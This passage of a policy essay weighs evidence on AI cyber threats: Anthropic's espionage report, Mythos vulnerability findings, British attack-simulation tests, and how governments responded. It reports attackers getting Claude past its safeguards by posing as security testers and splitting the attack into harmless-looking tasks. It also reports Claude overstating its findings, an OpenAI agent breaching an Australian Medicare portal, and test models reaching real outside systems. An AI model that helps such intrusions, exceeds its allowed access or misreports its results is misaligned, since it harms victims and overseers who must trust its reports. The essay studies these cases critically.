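Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued a much more specific warning six years later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

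The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, mostly with free tools that security testers already use. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The most widely repeated figure was that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic didn't explain what it had counted. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours on a break-in and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing it, which puts the human share of the time between about 1 and 14 per cent. That roughly fits the headline figure once the operators' preparation is added. But the share of work is a poor measure of danger, since an ordinary scanning program also runs with almost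 no human help. It would be more useful to know whether the group reached more targets, or harder ones, than it could have without Claude, but Anthropic offered no such comparison.

The critics mainly objected to the missing evidence. A security company that reports an attack normally publishes indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used, so that others can search their own networks and test the claim. Anthropic published none. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher called it a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The security company Volexity had shown a month earlier that such disclosure was possible, when it included technical traces in its report on a different group that it believed was using AI.

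Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. LeCun also had a stake, because Meta released such models. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had boasted that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompts. On inspection, the model appeared to have made up both the vulnerability and the fix.

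Anthropic volunteered in its espionage report that Claude had often exaggerated its findings to the attackers, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries. This counts in the report's favour, because a company that only wanted to advertise would have had little reason to mention it.

The general claim that hackers use AI in their operations has held up. Malpedia's catalogue entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links to Anthropic's next misuse report, from September 2026, and lists 37 group labels under it. In May 2026 Google announced that it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown flaw, the first such case. None of this confirms the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which only Anthropic has the records to check.

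### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

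*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company restricted the model. The company's researchers worried most that it could turn flaws into pieces of an exploit and join them into a complete attack. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan mention outside speculation that Anthropic simply lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone. The worry could be sincere even if chips were short, and weighing the two explanations would require knowledge of the company's internal planning.

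Some of the evidence was open to inspection from the first day. The best example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, the stretches of sent data that the other computer hasn't yet acknowledged, and works out where a new acknowledgement falls by subtracting one 32-bit number from another. An attacker could make the subtraction overflow by sending a number about two billion away from the real range. The same number then tested as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. OpenBSD deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The thousand runs of the model that turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

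The evidence on exploits was stronger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The paper also reports that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways into software overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

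Outsiders could not check the claim of "thousands" because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic was withholding the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them, which will let anyone confirm later that the company had found them when it said it had. This was better than the secrecy around Eligible Receiver, although nobody can tell from a fingerprint how serious a flaw is.

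### How many of the flaws were serious

Like earlier warnings, this one extrapolated from a small sample to a large total. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. If that held for the rest, Carlini and colleagues wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But the team sent the highest-rated findings to the reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues did state the condition alongside the estimate.

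Later reviews were less favourable. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were high or critical. If that share held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be that serious. The maintainers, who write and look after the software, gave lower ratings still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there, so the maintainers downgraded at least four in ten of the findings that the model had rated that high.

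That is inflation by a factor of somewhat less than two. By contrast, the headline figure for Michelangelo infections was 250 times the highest published estimate. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws in open-source software by May, and the partners reported more than ten thousand in their own products. Most of the partners' findings remain private, but some are visible in released software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with the older model.

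### The British tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, published the closest thing to a disinterested analysis. The institute has some stake in the subject because it exists in response to worries about AI, but it sells nothing and described the limits of its tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

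The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos got stuck on a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

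Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that a newer version completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six on the company attack could be chance. Completing the industrial simulation, which no model had solved before, is better evidence of progress.

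The institute had underestimated how fast the threat from AI cyber capabilities was growing, even while critics complained of hype about a single model. In November 2025 it estimated that these capabilities doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

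### "Overstated"

Those complaints began at once. CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that on 16 April the security company VulnCheck could attribute only one published vulnerability to the project. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. By 9 November VulnCheck's count was 442. The first count was bound to be small because it was taken nine days after the launch, and finders normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the maintainer repairs it.

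Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (20 May 2026) made a more careful case, based on interviews with security professionals. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, accepted that the model was a real technical advance but thought governments' reactions went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was confirming and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, noted that most attacks still didn't use AI and that some ransomware gangs already needed less than an hour for an attack.

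Evans sells software that finds vulnerabilities, so he competes with Anthropic, the company he is writing about. His argument is still a good one against expecting an immediate wave of attacks, and no such wave came. It is weaker against the longer-term warning. The researcher with early access also said that Mythos needed less skilful instructions than earlier models, which makes attacks easier. Schneier and Raghavan reconcile the two positions by calling Mythos "a real but incremental step" in a series that adds up to a large change within five years.

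### Found, reported and fixed

By November the argument had moved to repairs. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) gives these figures for open-source software at 2 November, for all Claude models together:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
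| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, without the outside check (part of the 5,087) | 3,225 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the first and last rows and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that 629 is larger than 217 because it includes repairs that maintainers released without answering Anthropic's report. Maintainers had repaired 12 per cent of the flaws they had heard about, which is still low but 20 times the 0.6 per cent in VulnCheck's comparison. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its count leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

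Later accounts misreported percentages, as they had with the Pentagon's 250,000 attacks. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 4,866 of 5,276 validated findings, "almost 13%", had reached maintainers. The correct share is 92 per cent, and 13 per cent is the share of all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's advertised accuracy of 94.2 per cent also needs care, because it covers only the sixth of the findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

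The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, shows what the figures mean to a maintainer. Anthropic presented five findings as confirmed, but Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found one vulnerability, "as in singular one". A community effort then found 18 more, all of low or medium severity and one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In the autumn Anthropic sent 45 more reports. By early November the project had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg accepts that such reports help improve the program, but adds that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. He called the severity of the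 findings trivial and said the project might reconsider taking part. Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, so it is probably a hard test for any tool.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people could not check the findings fast enough, and it now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. It also publishes corrections. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three November totals went down because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. The Pentagon's estimate was never publicly corrected. The backlog is also a security risk, because more than 31,000 candidate flaws have had no outside review, and a thief who copied the list would learn of them before the people who run the software.

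### Are attackers using more flaws?

VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI with most of the growth. Anthropic's 442 vulnerabilities are about half a per cent of the 2026 total, so the growth comes from many people using many tools. Part of it is unrelated to AI, because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers.

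Sceptics point out that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, and that this share has not risen. The claim is accurate and easily misread. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Other counts suggest a smaller rise:

| Source | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November against 2025 | Slightly more than doubled | Steady share of about 1.4%, which implies a similar rise |
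| Cisco's research unit Talos, compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | From 5,045 a month to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures average about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up two thirds from about 11 a month in 2025. The three sources define exploitation differently, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones because the two totals grow for different reasons. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published in October. All three sources still show that exploitation rose, though no faster than discovery.

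Hinton (2026) reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Before June, the company had averaged about 100 flaws a month. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the rest either never posed much risk or were repaired in time, and the count doesn't show which.

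Where exploitation did grow, it was mostly for an old reason. Google's researchers told Greig (2026), a reporter at The Record, that the increase came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that vendors had already patched and announced. Criminals can give an AI model the old and new versions of a program and have it work out what the patch fixed. This most endangers people who install updates late, as NotPetya's victims did in 2017.

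### Biology, cryptography and a health portal

AI companies have also warned that their models could help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is better evidence than any questionnaire about what a model knows, because much laboratory work depends on manual skill.

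The result limits how large the danger could be but does not rule it out. If the 153 people were split into two equal groups of about 76, and half of the unaided group succeeded at a task, the trial would reliably detect the AI's help only if it raised success to more than 70 per cent. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026. But it is strong evidence against any claim that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

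Two events from 2026 point the other way. HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a scheme meant to be as hard to break as a 128-bit key, halving leaves the equivalent of 64 bits and reduces the work of breaking it by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

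This is the strongest kind of evidence for a capability, because any cryptographer can check the attack and the people with the most reason to dispute it conceded. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack caused no losses. AI also helped defenders here, since they found the weakness before the government adopted the scheme.

The other event involved a real system, a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, breached the portal in June, and the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

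The breach proves that an agent can get into a government system outside any test, which no scenario or simulation could prove. It doesn't show how often this happens, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the 19 incidents could have come from thousands of agent runs or hundreds of millions. The delay in telling the government is more troubling than the damage because, like the Pentagon's secrecy over Moonlight Maze, it kept the facts from people who needed to assess the danger.

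### Washington's response

American officials took the Mythos warning seriously from the start. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Officials disagreed about Anthropic, however. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk while other parts of the government were asking for access to its model.

In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, the kind of power that limited encryption software in the 1990s, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's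 request.

An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The argument depends on companies' expectations, since a firm that has watched a competitor lose two products overnight has good reason to get approval before it launches anything, whatever the order calls the arrangement.

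There are also arguments against calling this licensing. Congress has passed no licensing law, companies don't have to apply for anything, and the government acted against Anthropic after release, which looks more like a product recall. But even if "licensing" is the wrong word, the government has the main power of a licensing authority without the published criteria and appeal process that would come with a formal licence. In November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would bring the same treatment for a different company.

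Anthropic, which had warned the loudest, lost its best products for 19 days. This complicates the accusation that it exaggerates for profit. Its warnings may have been sincere, or it may have misjudged how the government would react to them.

### Verdicts still open

The case of GPT-2 is closed. The danger of that particular model was small, and the delay was cheap.

It is unknown whether the restricted release of Mythos prevented attacks, because the preparedness paradox applies. A fair test would compare products whose makers had early access with similar products whose makers did not, and count the flaws that attackers exploit in each as equally capable models spread. The makers with early access produce some of the most attractive targets, so the comparison would need to use each product's record before April 2026 as a baseline.

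The number of serious flaws will become clearer as maintainers work through the backlog. Anthropic has promised to replace its fingerprints with full details once the disclosure periods end, and anyone can then check the April claims against them. Questions about the espionage report could be settled sooner if Anthropic let a government agency or another security company examine its records of the campaign and publish a judgement.

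A biology trial of late-2026 models with several hundred participants would be much more informative than the existing one. Ideally, it would include people with some laboratory training.

The dispute over licensing can't be settled unless a company refuses early access and releases a frontier model anyway. If the government allowed the release, the nominally voluntary framework would also be voluntary in practice.

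## Matching government response to the evidence on AI

In October 2026 *Axios* reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack on banking, the internet or even power and water, and they expected it within six to twelve months. They were hurrying to brief members of Congress. Lawson, the critic of cyber-doom scenarios, noted that RAND had used the same name for its 1990s games. A government weighing such a warning has to decide whether the old scares are a useful guide, and then how much evidence it needs before acting.

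### Two readings of the past

Lawson thinks the companies are repeating an old story in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after a disaster or out of enough fear of one. He compares the exercises to marketing aimed at Congress, though he accepts that planning for emergencies is useful. His best evidence concerns Iran. In one of RAND's games, Iran launched devastating computer attacks during a crisis in the Middle East. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson judges cyberattacks to have been Iran's least effective response so far.

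Lawson (2026) is also good at spotting weak claims. After hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets on 11 October, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote that AI agents may have helped. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson followed Marcus's link and found a page that didn't mention agents. Experts had told *Politico* that the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. The French case resembles the Brazilian blackout that was blamed on hackers, but a weak claim about AI agents isn't evidence that the danger from them is small.

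Mueller notes that after the First World War, a British prime minister and many others predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving towards nuclear war and did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller expects that fears about AI will not come true either. He adds that today's alarmists hedge more, because anyone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance within a decade can claim to have been 90 per cent right if it doesn't happen.

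Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because fear of nuclear war may be part of the reason governments avoided one. The next European war also killed tens of millions of people, so his earliest example is of an exaggerated but real danger.

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) reports that, on his reading, American spy agencies think AI magnifies existing threats. He calls these agencies "far from immune to threat inflation", which makes their relative calm more persuasive. But magnifying an existing threat can matter a great deal. NotPetya combined a known exploit with stolen passwords and caused billions of dollars in damage.

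Y2K has been the most popular comparison, and it appears in the title of Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026). In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), the technology writer Dash uses it to describe a real threat, although most people who compare something to Y2K mean a fuss about nothing. Writing three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, he argued that the date bug had been dangerous and that experts around the world had averted the worst of it. This time, he wrote, nobody knows which systems have the fault or "what date the new millennium starts".

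Dash's account of 2000 leaves out Quiggin's main point, that countries spending little on Y2K did about as well as those spending heavily. The differences Dash identifies between Y2K and AI are more useful than the resemblance. Programmers in 1999 knew what fault they were looking for and when it would occur, and most official Y2K bodies closed within months because the date had passed. A response to AI has no such date, so it will end only if someone specifies when it should.

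### Does the comparison hold?

Mueller lists only forecasts that failed, and Jen Easterly lists only disasters that followed ignored warnings, so neither list can show how often forecasts fail. A fairer sample would take every computing danger that witnesses raised before one Senate committee over several years and compare each with what happened. It would include L0pht's exaggerated boast about taking down the Internet and its complaint about liability, which was not exaggerated. It would also include dull, forgotten warnings that came to nothing. Until someone does this work, the history can show how warnings go wrong but not how often.

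Mueller is right that a quiet decade would settle little, because a single probabilistic forecast is hard to refute. The companies' forecast of a major attack within a year is easier to check, although a company could still credit its own precautions if October 2027 passes without one.

AI also differs from the old threats in how fast it changes. The Michelangelo virus and the Y2K bug stayed the same while people prepared for them. The British AI Security Institute estimates that AI cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, or increase almost sixfold in a year, so a reassuring test result goes out of date quickly. Testers can also run out of hard tests. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities.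 METR still thought the model was unlikely to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Rapid change is a good reason to test again every few months, but it doesn't make any particular forecast of disaster more credible, because defenders get better tools too.

The victims of most past scares could undo the damage. Merchants refunded the customers they had charged twice in January 2000, and a trucking firm could install its missing upgrade. Victims could not undo harm that involved secrets or lives, such as the theft of files in Moonlight Maze or the harm to pregnancies in Sheffield. Similarly, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced it to, but nobody can recall a model once someone has published or stolen its weights, the numbers that make it work. Past scares are therefore a better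 guide to attacks on software, which owners can patch, than to a model that anyone can copy or a disaster that kills everyone.

Outsiders could check some of the old claims far more easily than others. Any owner could inspect their own code for the Y2K bug, while the Pentagon kept its evidence on the power grid secret. Outsiders can also check only some claims about AI. A cryptographer can verify the attack on HAWK, and programmers can read the repairs to Firefox, but only the companies hold their unreleased models and the records of what those models did. The history is a good guide here because the least accurate numbers were those that outsiders could not recalculate.

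### The cost-loss rule

Economists have a simple rule for deciding when a precaution is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's cost. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Acting costs C and leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

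p × r × L > C

A measure pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of C ÷ (r × L), where C is the measure's cost, r is the share of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. For example, if a measure costs $8 billion, about what the US federal government spent on its own Y2K repairs, and would prevent 80 per cent of a $200 billion loss, the threshold is 8 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 5 per cent. The table varies the figures, which are all invented for illustration.

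| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Loss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | $8 billion | 0.8 | $200 billion | 5% |
| The same, with the loss inflated 100 times | $8 billion | 0.8 | $20 trillion | 0.05% |
| Critical systems only | $2 billion | 0.7 | $200 billion | 1.4% |
| Everything else, after the critical systems | $6 billion | 0.1 | $200 billion | 30% |

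If the true probability is 1 per cent, the whole programme saves $1.6 billion on average but costs $8 billion, so it is a bad buy. If the loss is inflated 100 times, the programme appears to save $160 billion and looks like a bargain. Errors of that size do happen. Estimates of the Morris worm's cost varied by a factor of 100, as did the estimates McAfee gave reporters for Michelangelo.

The last two rows show why a government should assess the parts of a programme separately. A programme may be worthwhile as a whole even when most of the spending within it is not. At a probability of 6 per cent, the whole programme clears the 5 per cent threshold. Repairing the critical systems is clearly worthwhile, but repairing the rest is not. Quiggin made a similar complaint about Y2K, though without a formal calculation.

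### Why reversible measures need less evidence

If a government can stop a measure, it risks only the money it spends before learning that the danger isn't real. Suppose a permanent measure costs an unrecoverable $8 billion and prevents $160 billion in losses if the danger is real. A temporary version costs $400 million for a year and gives the same protection while it lasts. Tests during that year establish whether the danger is real, and the government spends the $8 billion only if it is. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, this cautious plan costs an average of 0.4 + 8*p* billion dollars and saves 160*p* billion, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 0.26 per cent. Committing the $8 billion at once is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 5 per cent, a threshold about 19 times as high.

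The calculation assumes that the tests give a clear answer and that the government then acts on it. The second assumption is weaker because prosecutors, agencies and companies build on a measure while it lasts, and it can be reversed only if someone has the power and a reason to do so. Millions of websites still supported export-grade encryption in 2015, although officials had abandoned it around 2000.

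Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 kept the full model from researchers for nine months, which was a modest loss. Withholding a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from the people who fix them. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, therefore makes more sense than simply delaying release, provided the company chooses the defenders well.

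### Where the rule breaks down

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate p. The rule is still useful in reverse, for calculating how high p would have to be to justify a given cost. Mueller did this for terrorism in 2011, when he and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the growth in American homeland security spending since 2001 would pay for itself only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb. That is more than four a day, which is clearly implausible even without a precise probability of attack.

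Working backwards fails when the loss has no sensible limit. If human extinction counts as the loss of eight billion lives at $1 million each, well below the value American agencies put on a life, then L is $8,000 trillion. The $8 billion programme would then be worth buying at any probability above one in 800,000, and nobody can show that an imagined danger is less likely than that. A rule that approves every measure against a large enough catastrophe can't help anyone choose between those measures, and it gives an advantage to whoever imagines the worst catastrophe.

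In such cases the useful question is how large r is. People argue at length about the probability of extinction, but far less about whether a licence or a pause would prevent 80 per cent of the danger, prevent none of it, or push research towards less careful developers. If r could be zero or negative, a huge L makes a mistake worse instead of making the measure safer. Someone who proposes an expensive measure against extinction should therefore explain, in steps that others can test, how it would work. It is less expensive to start with measures that ordinary losses already justify. Patching software faster, for example, would have been worthwhile against NotPetya alone, and it would also help against a much more capable attacker.

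### Policy designs tried on past cases

Incident reporting would have helped with Moonlight Maze, because the intruders copied files from many institutions for two years and each victim could have warned the others. But a reporting requirement covers only the break-ins that someone notices, and the Pentagon's testers found that their targets noticed one in 25.

Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had got into real outside systems three times during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the open internet. Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the scan missed a set. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting records requested by METR, an outside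 organization, and identified a fourth incident from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's report also gives a denominator, which OpenAI's list of 19 incidents lacked, though many of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do harm.

The definition of an incident matters as much as it did for "attacks" on the Pentagon. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that broke into a health portal but hurt nobody.

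The Clipper chip offers evidence on independent testing, because the government invited outsiders to check it. In 1993 a panel of five cryptographers examined the secret algorithm and reported no significant risk that anyone would break it. That finding was sound, but it covered only the algorithm. A year later Matt Blaze found that users could defeat the police access field, a separate part of the design. If Blaze had needed the NSA's permission to publish, the public might have gone on thinking that the panel had cleared the whole chip. Testers therefore need to choose some of the questions themselves.

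**Commitments triggered by measured capabilities** tie an action to a test result rather than a date or forecast. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that passes a certain biology test until it has added specified safeguards. This approach would have suited the 1990s limit on exported encryption. If the permitted key length had risen whenever an ordinary computer network could break keys of the current length, it would have moved above 40 bits in 1995, when Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key. Triggers can also scale back precautions. A pre-agreed trigger would have ended most of the checking of embedded chips for year 2000 failures once tests had shown that hardly any would fail.

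The design's weakness is that whoever makes the promise may also be able to change it. According to a list of criticisms by the advocate Nathan Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic also announced updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A threshold set two years earlier may well be wrong, so some freedom to revise it is reasonable. But a revision is more credible if someone else approves it, or if the company must announce it before it has a model close to the threshold.

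Sunset clauses would supply the end date that AI lacks. If the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 had expired after six years, Congress would have had to vote on it soon after the Neidorf trial, with the story of the $79,449 document fresh in mind. It might still have broadened the law, as it did in all five amendments. A deadline alone also gives leverage to anyone who can block the vote, as happened with the 2015 information sharing act. No government produced a serious independent evaluation for Y2K, and a sunset clause would work better with one due some months before the vote.

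Protection for researchers covers outsiders who look for faults without permission. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research would not have helped the student whom Voatz referred to state authorities, because it restrains only federal prosecutors. A useful protection would have to cover state law, civil suits and the terms of service that researchers break when they test a product. Those terms are also a problem for people who test AI models by trying to make them misbehave, since a company can close their accounts. In 2024 several researchers proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to punish such work. It would cost little and could be withdrawn, so the cost-loss rule requires little evidence to justify it. However, it would not give outsiders access to a company's unreleased models.

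### How much proof should come first

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should rest on evidence. Bommasani and a partly overlapping group made the general case in *Science* the same year, arguing that scientific understanding should shape policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. The California report accepts forecasts, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence along with harms that have already occurred, so its approach does not require waiting for a disaster.

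The California report uses history differently from Lawson and Mueller, drawing on the cases of the internet, tobacco and energy. It uses the internet to show that early choices are hard to undo, which fits the history of a network built on trust among its users that opened to business without a review. Tobacco and oil companies knew a good deal about the harm their products did and publicly disputed it, so the report recommends disclosure and third-party evaluation.

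Tobacco companies played down a danger, and antivirus companies gained by playing one up. AI companies have reasons to do both. A claim that a model can break into any system advertises the model, while a report that it broke into a system without permission puts customers off. These incentives should lead companies to exaggerate what their models can do and understate their failures to control them. The evidence fits this expectation only loosely. Reviewers and maintainers marked down the severity of Mythos's findings, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about its agent's breach for months, but Anthropic volunteered that its model had invented results.

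Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a standard of proof can be too high. They note that industries called for more evidence to delay regulation in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They propose that governments start with regulation that produces information. They list 15 goals, such as registering models, requiring outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

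Their two historical cases are as selective as Mueller's, since both dangers turned out to be real. The invasion of Iraq shows the opposite error, in which a government acted on alarming claims with too little proof. Still, the two sides differ less than their titles suggest, because both want governments to collect evidence before they know how large the danger is. They disagree about what a government may do in the meantime. The cost-loss rule suggests that the standard of proof should rise with the cost of a measure and the difficulty of undoing it. A plausible danger is enough to justify compulsory incident reports, while a licensing system that could keep small firms out of the market needs much stronger evidence.

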